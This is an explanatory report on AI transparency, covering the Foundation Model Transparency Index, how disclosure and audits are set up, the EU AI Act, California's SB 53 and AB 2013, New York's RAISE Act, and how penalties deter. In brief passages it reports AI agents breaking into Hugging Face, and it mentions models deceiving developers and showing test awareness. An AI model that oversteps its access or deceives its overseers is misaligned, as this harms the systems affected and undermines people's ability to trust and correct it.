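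The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The scores are weak evidence of this, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Other signs of a decline are stronger. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and the number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7.

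The Index has changed what some companies publish. For the 2024 edition, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index for some of those disclosures. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences in transparency between companies mainly to how much each one prioritises it, and less to industry-wide incentives. IBM earned all 34 points for inputs and Mistral earned none, so companies have some choice. But some also have more to lose by disclosing. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a rival would gain much less from its recipe than from a frontier developer's. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the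 Index scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

A company could in principle score 100 with invented answers. Writer, for instance, got a point for disclosing that its model cost around $7–8 million to build, which outsiders would struggle to confirm. The most useful indicators for an auditor are the few about whether outsiders can repeat a test, and companies did badly on them. Two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

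Still, a specific false statement is riskier for a company than silence, because a former employee or a leaked document can contradict it. The Index gives auditors claims to check, but ranking companies by truthfulness would require testing a random sample of each company's claims.

#### Customers, insurers and investors

The three top companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. According to the Index, the four such companies in the ranking earned around five times as many points for inputs as the others. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have good reason to ask how the developer made it. But the fourth company, Amazon, scored only 39 overall, and another company declined to take part because it considered such transparency inappropriate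 for firms that sell to businesses. A large customer can also get its answers under a confidentiality agreement, without the information becoming public.

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects business customers, insurers and investors to start demanding audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). His institute promotes audits, and one of its donors is an AI insurance company.

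Insurance could make the theory of disclosure work in practice. Suppose a policy pays $100 million if a lab causes an accident, and the insurer thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. A fair premium is $1.05 million. If an audit convinced the insurer that the chance was 0.1%, the premium would fall to $100,000, and the saving might pay for the audit. However, Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic risks, so they can't offer such discounts until audits exist. The $100 million limit also gives the insurer no reason to care whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion.

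Investors also want to avoid hidden risks. Kahn adds that if a lab listed its shares and skipped audits, shareholders could sue if a problem later sank the share price. For now, commercial pressure seems to favour disclosing good news. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published capability results, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch.

#### Computing for outside replication

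Free computing makes it cheaper for outsiders to test a claim. Five of the companies in the Index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclose that they give outside researchers credits for using their models. Credits can pay for rerunning a benchmark but not for retraining a model, and the lab decides who gets them. A public fund like the one Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 would take that decision away from the lab. It would also give labs a reason to be accurate, since exaggerating a score is riskier when outsiders can afford to repeat the test.

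### What a lab loses by speaking up

A safety warning can help a lab's competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to flaws they needed to fix, but it also revealed to rivals how capable the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, a lab with a more valuable lead stays silent more often because it has more to lose if rivals speed up.

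In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for publishing raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if labs could not publish warnings. If the reward stays at its original level and labs can also report confidentially to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and reporting lowers the risk of an accident more than six times as much as it does without the confidential channel.

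Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and concedes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI's rush to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour shows that labs react to news of each other's progress. The model also implies, reassuringly, that if a lab's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects that benefit to outweigh the danger from a faster rival.

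Candour also attracts criticism. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's April announcement as "fear-based marketing". cheema could object to Anthropic's figures on test awareness only because Anthropic had published them, and a lab that never measured test awareness would have avoided the objection. Critics can remove this disadvantage by treating a missing result as at least as bad as a disappointing one, as buyers do in the theory.

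A published finding can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is one reason companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and that copyright cases discourage them from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Staying silent protects a company only partly, because a court can order it to hand over its internal records.

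## Laws that require disclosure or audits

Governments can demand information that labs would not volunteer. As of 6 December 2026, three laws require disclosures from companies that build advanced AI models: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 and AB 2013. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent, although members of Congress have proposed several.

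A law can require a lab to publish a policy that describes, for example, how it tests models for dangerous abilities. It can require the lab to report results, such as a score of 54% on a weapons test. Or it can require the lab to supply evidence, such as the questions, the transcripts or access to the model, so that others can check the result. A lab that only has to publish policies and report results can comply without making any of its claims auditable. Of the four laws, only the AI Act clearly requires such evidence, and the evidence goes to regulators and selected evaluators, not to the public.

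### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. It applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and leave the core duties for general-purpose models in place.

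Under Article 53, developers must write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. Free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they carry systemic risk. Every developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

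The Commission's template for that summary is more specific than the Act. The developer names the main public datasets it used, gives the size of the training data in broad ranges, and lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list fewer. A novelist could learn that a developer had scraped a site hosting pirated books, if the developer took enough content from it for the site to be listed. She still couldn't tell whether her book remained in the data after filtering. The template requires much less detail about privately licensed data, to protect trade secrets.

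Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

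Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the day they release the model. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples show what a test looks like, but they're a weak check on the score. If a lab had graded 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including a wrong grade. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 samples would raise the chance to 96%.

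The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the signatory searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the signatory must give some evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This limit is firmer than the terms OpenAI announced for its embedded assessors, which let OpenAI request delays of unspecified length.

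Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

Article 92 of the Act goes further than the Code and also binds companies that didn't sign the Code. If a developer's documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Article 92 imposes the clearest duty to supply evidence in any of the four laws, but it applies only when the AI Office decides to use it.

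### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have yearly revenue above $500 million.

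California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the law's central section, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that it uses only internally. The developer chooses the thresholds.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The section doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A system card counts if it contains the required information, so a lab that already publishes thorough cards may have little to add.

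Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These confidential summaries address a serious gap in public reporting, since a developer can use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another state or federal law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A bare label such as "[Appendix redacted]" would be acceptable only if any further description would cause harm. However, nobody routinely compares the full and redacted versions.

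The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Therefore, even if they are misleading, most announcements about theorems, mathematics scores and training methods fall outside SB 53.

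California's frontier-AI law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law mostly limits these to incidents involving death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The most serious public incident of the summer, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, did not trigger the duty to report, as Goyal and colleagues note.

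### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was originally more demanding. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. Those records would have been close to the evidence an auditor needs, although developers would not have had to publish all of them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law (MultiState,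 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and adopted California's definition of the models covered.

The requirement for replicable records is absent from the amended text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The duties to publish a framework and summarise risk assessments closely follow SB 53, as do the rules on redaction. New York is stricter in a few respects:

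- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter.
- The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days.
- A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers share its costs.

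New York's definition of a critical safety incident is almost the same as California's, so the Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't count in New York either. The EU's Code is broader, since signatories are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, normally within five days.

The new office can also write rules, and the Act expressly lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could ask for test protocols, or for the number of attempts behind a result. Such rules could restore some of what the amendments removed, but the office hasn't yet had the chance to write them.

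### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 deals only with training data, but it covers many more developers. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, even if the system is free. It covers systems released since January 2022 and has no minimum company size, so a two-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to Californians may have to comply. The law exempts some systems, such as those whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft.

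Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law does not require anyone outside the developer to check the summary, and it has no redaction clause like the one in SB 53.

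Disclosures under AB 2013 have so far been vague. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. A reader can't tell which sources went into which model. Unlike the EU's template, the law doesn't require a list of scraped domains.

### The four laws compared

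| Law | Who must comply | What they must provide | Who sees it | Outside check | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Developers that put a model on the EU market | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | The public gets the data summary; the AI Office gets documentation on request | None routinely; the AI Office can test the model | Less detail on licensed data; regulators keep trade secrets confidential |
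| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Safety tests and incident reports; under the Code, a full report on each model | Mostly the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | External evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Public summaries can omit sensitive information |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with most duties for those earning over $500 million | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | The public; confidential summaries on internal use and incident reports go to the state | None, but the developer must disclose whether it used evaluators | Allowed for five reasons, with a justification |
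| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Almost the same as SB 53, for models in New York | Almost the same as SB 53, plus an ownership statement | The public and a state office | None, unless the office adds one | Almost the same as SB 53 |
| AB 2013 | Anyone offering a generative AI system to Californians, with a few exemptions | Summary of training data on twelve topics | The public | None | No clause |

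### One model under all four laws

Suppose a California lab with revenue of $2 billion trains Model M, the invented model whose weapons test appeared earlier. The training run takes 90 days and 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2027, the lab releases Model M as a chatbot in California, New York and the EU. The lab has signed the EU's Code. One of the lab's safety findings is that Model M scored 54% on the Virus X questions, below the lab's threshold of 60%.

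The EU's rules apply first. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold for systemic risk or learning that it will. If training runs at a steady pace, Model M passes 10^25 operations on the third day. By then, the lab should already have published a framework under SB 53, which also covers developers that have only started training such a model. If the lab's engineers use Model M before its release and the lab assesses the catastrophic risk of that use, it must send summaries of the assessment to California and, from January, New York. The lab must also file its ownership statement in New York.

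The lab must have several documents ready by 1 March. One system card can satisfy both states, and one well-designed data summary might satisfy both AB 2013 and the EU. The report for the AI Office needs to be much fuller, with a description of the Virus X test, at least five randomly chosen questions with the model's answers, and any reports by external evaluators.

The lab largely decides how much readers learn about the 54%. It could publish the full finding with only the hazardous details redacted, or publish the one-sentence version and call that a summary of the assessment and its result. Regulators might reject so brief a summary, but neither state's law expressly requires the lab to disclose the number of questions, the threshold for this test or the version number. The lab could also omit the 54% from every public document without making a false statement.

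The AI Office can also demand access to test Model M with questions of its own, and the external evaluators can test the model too. None of the four laws gives a biologist in Los Angeles the right to see the questions, query the version without safeguards, or read the AI Office's copy of the report. If the lab also announces that Model M has solved 50 open problems in mathematics, none of the laws entitles her to the prompts or the number of failed attempts.

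### Federal orders and voluntary pledges

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal any state law. Overriding one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress that preempts it, and Congress has passed no such act for SB 53, AB 2013 or RAISE.

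The administration has since moved towards voluntary testing. An order in June 2026 told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (Axios, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory approval (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). Only the government gets evidence about a model under this arrangement.

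In September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract in December, even if it got the first report years later.

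### Three federal proposals

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its main requirements are model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills it covers had reached the House floor by 17 September.

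Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

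| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; testing before internal use as well as release |

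The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expand outside evaluation. Its evaluators would have a legal right to work inside each company, whereas METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement. Its testing before internal use would also catch dangers that a review at release misses. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and frontier models change a great deal in that time.

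FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on bodies outside the government, which could hire specialists more easily and publish more freely. If labs chose and paid these bodies, the bills would reproduce the conflicts of interest that already affect voluntary audits. None of these proposals is law, and their text could change substantially in the new Congress.

### Cost, security and false reassurance

Most duties in SB 53 and RAISE apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which writing a safety report is a small expense. At the price per operation of the small training run discussed earlier, 10^26 operations would cost about $66 million. The usual objection to such laws, that compliance costs money and favours companies that can afford lawyers, is therefore weak against these two. It is stronger against AB 2013, which has no such threshold, although a short summary needn't cost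 much either.

Disclosure can also help attackers, so the frontier laws allow redaction and send the most sensitive material to officials. Those officials then hold many secrets worth stealing. New York requires its office to restrict access to reports on internal use and exempts them from public-records requests. But the office can pass them to other government bodies, so they could leak from more places. The SAFE AI Act proposes giving evaluators access to unreleased models, and those evaluators would need much stronger security than an office that receives summaries.

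Critics on the safety side worry more that weak laws will reassure people without protecting them. A customer may assume that someone has checked a legally required report, but California doesn't require anyone to check it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules than Congress does.

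Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that a required statement gives the authorities something to enforce. Before SB 53, a lab could drop its safety framework at any time. Now a large developer must follow its framework and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. New York's legislature also found that voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient across developers. These are good reasons to have the laws, but they don't address the concern about unchecked reports. Even a modest requirement would help, such as having an outsider compare each published summary with the lab's internal assessment.

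### The First Amendment challenge to AB 2013

Some companies also object that disclosure laws force them to speak. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. On appeal, it added that rivals could use even a partial list of sources to learn which data to collect.

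The free-speech argument depends heavily on how strictly the courts review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. California wants the more lenient test for factual statements about products. It argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and understand their possible biases, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret the law would force it to publish. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state's claim that the law advances "an important governmental interest".

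On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

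OpenAI's summary suggests that a company can describe its data without giving away much of value, which weakens xAI's claim about trade secrets. But the summary is so vague that it is of little use to someone comparing AI systems, and this weakens California's case for requiring one. xAI's best argument may be that the requirement itself is vague. The ruling, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), describes a summary "addressing, but not limited to" the twelve topics, so a company can't be sure when it has disclosed enough. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

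Supporters think the state should have considerable room to require disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urges the court to let governments require accurate, useful information about commercial products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, which suggests the burden is tolerable, at least for large companies.

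Lawfare expects the decision to affect other AI transparency laws. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to legal challenge in one respect, because it requires a lab to describe its judgements about risk as well as facts about its products. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that a California law probably violated the Constitution by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A lab could argue that "catastrophic risk" is similarly contested. The state could answer that a test score and the number of questions behind it are facts. A law that required more evidence and less opinion might therefore be easier to defend.

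## How disclosure duties are enforced

Enforcing a disclosure duty takes five steps. Somebody notices a possible breach, the authorities obtain evidence, they show that the company is responsible, a regulator or court imposes a sanction, and the company corrects the record. Suppose the lab behind Model M published a score of 54% on the Virus X test when the real score was 64%, above the lab's own threshold. Authorities in some jurisdictions could deal with this much more easily than those in others.

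### From suspicion to a corrected record

Nobody could tell from the lab's public documents that the 54% was false. An employee would have to report it, or an outsider with access would have to repeat the test. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Freshfields, a law firm, adds that a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk.

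California makes it harder for outsiders to notice a breach. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from public-records requests, according to CalMatters. The exemption protects real secrets, but it also prevents journalists from comparing what a lab told the public with what it told the state.

The EU has by far the strongest powers to obtain evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission's access when it tests a model under *Article 92* of the AI Act to include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

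A lab that could watch the evaluators' queries could tighten its safeguards just for them. The ban on logging helps prevent this, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. In the Model M case, the evaluators could themselves ask version 2.1 the 400 questions.

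Officials in California and New York have no right to test a model, so a state attorney general would have to use general investigative powers and, after suing, the court's power to make the lab hand over documents. These powers could well uncover the 64% figure if someone recorded it.

The authorities must then show that the lab was at fault. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. California and New York make an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that softened SB 53. If someone at the lab had typed 54 instead of 64, the lab might have a defence, but it would have none if a manager had seen the real score before publication.

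The Commission imposes fines itself, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. The Commission has five years to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and a judge decides whether to impose them.

All three regimes give the least attention to correcting the record. None of their penalty provisions expressly requires a lab to publish the true figure. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, which cover evaluation results, so the Commission could ask for a corrected report. But that report would go to the AI Office, and readers of the system card might still see the 54% figure.

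### Which cap applies to which breach

A false safety report about Model M would fall under the European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets a separate cap on fines for developers of general-purpose models. The fines of up to 7% of turnover often quoted in news stories about the AI Act are for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Who acts |
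|---|---|---|
| EU: a developer of a general-purpose model breaks the Act's rules, misleads the Commission, ignores a requested measure or refuses access | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission |
| EU: a company uses a banned AI practice | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities |
| EU: a company misleads a national authority | 1% or €7.5 million, usually whichever is higher | National authorities |
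| California: a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court |
| New York, from 1 January 2027: the same breaches | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, in court |
| New York: a large developer files no ownership statement, or a false one | $1,000 a day | The new state office |

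The state figures come from California Statutes' *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* and New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both states had considered much larger penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California's bill once capped penalties at $10 million, and New York's original law capped them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

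The state laws forbid all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalties apply only to large ones. A developer with revenue of $400 million could break the rule without risking these fines. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no penalty clause, so officials would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition.

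### The arithmetic of deterrence

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it will have to pay, F is the size of the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. With a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the rule deters only breaches worth less than $100,000.

Frontier developers can gain far more than that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue. If a company of that size skipped a required assessment, released a model a week early, and earned 1% more that week, it would gain about $13 million before costs.

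| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Chance of paying needed to deter a $13 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, one later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| Proposed federal bill, 90 days at $250,000 a day | $22.5 million | 3 hours | 58% |
| EU, 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | $2 billion | 11 days | 0.6% |

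The daily penalty comes from a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill is not law.

A cap set as a share of turnover rises as a company grows, but with a lag, because the EU's cap uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would put the cap at about $170 million, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. The €15 million alternative matters for smaller developers. It is 30% of a year's revenue for a developer with a turnover of €50 million.

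These are all maximums. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, and a first offence would probably bring a fine of much less than 3%. California's Attorney General could count several violations in one case, but would need 14 at the full $1 million to exceed the gain in the example. Considering money alone, the state penalties are too small to deter the largest labs.

### Bans, court orders and reputation

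Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Losing customers as a result can cost the developer more than a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests a breach.

If the EU provided 15% of Anthropic's revenue (an assumed figure), a ban on all its models there would cost the company about $28 million a day. After 74 days, the lost revenue would exceed the $2 billion fine in the table. A ban would also hurt European customers who did nothing wrong, so the Commission is likely to reserve it for serious cases. The threat still gives a developer a strong reason to answer questions quickly.

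A court can issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop making a claim or to change how it tests its models. An injunction works even when the fine is trivial, because a company that disobeys it faces further penalties. Damage to a company's reputation can also be a penalty, and it doesn't require a court. If a company worth $500 billion lost 1% of its value, its owners would lose $5 billion, or 5,000 times California's maximum fine. But investors react only to what they find out, and they may care less about a misreported weapons test than about a misreported profit.

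### Whistleblowers

An employee is the person most likely to know that Model M really scored 64%. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 prohibits contracts and policies that stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and prohibits retaliation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The scientist who ran the Virus X test would probably qualify, but a press officer who saw somebody change the score might not.

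Employees can sue, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees under the act. An engineer who lost her job and her shares in the company would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as California's general whistleblower statute. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

In July 2024, before any of these laws took effect, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. A contract that discourages staff from reporting can block enforcement before a regulator hears of a problem.

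### Consumer, securities and contract law

Older laws against deception cover claims that the AI laws leave out, such as a false mathematics score. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers. The settlement is a good model for correcting false claims, though Workado was a small company whose product was easy to test.

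Florida is trying this route against a frontier developer. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and disgorgement, which means handing over profits made by breaking the law. Disgorgement would directly reduce G in the deterrence formula. The state still has to prove its accusations. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the maximum penalty for 1,300 customers would match the $13 million gain.

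Securities law protects investors by prohibiting false statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and half-truths that leave out something needed to make a statement accurate. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule. A lab that told investors its model had "passed every weapons test" while hiding the 64% could therefore be liable, but one that never mentioned the tests would be much safer, which gives labs a reason not to publish their results.

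The SEC has already punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that did not develop frontier models, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

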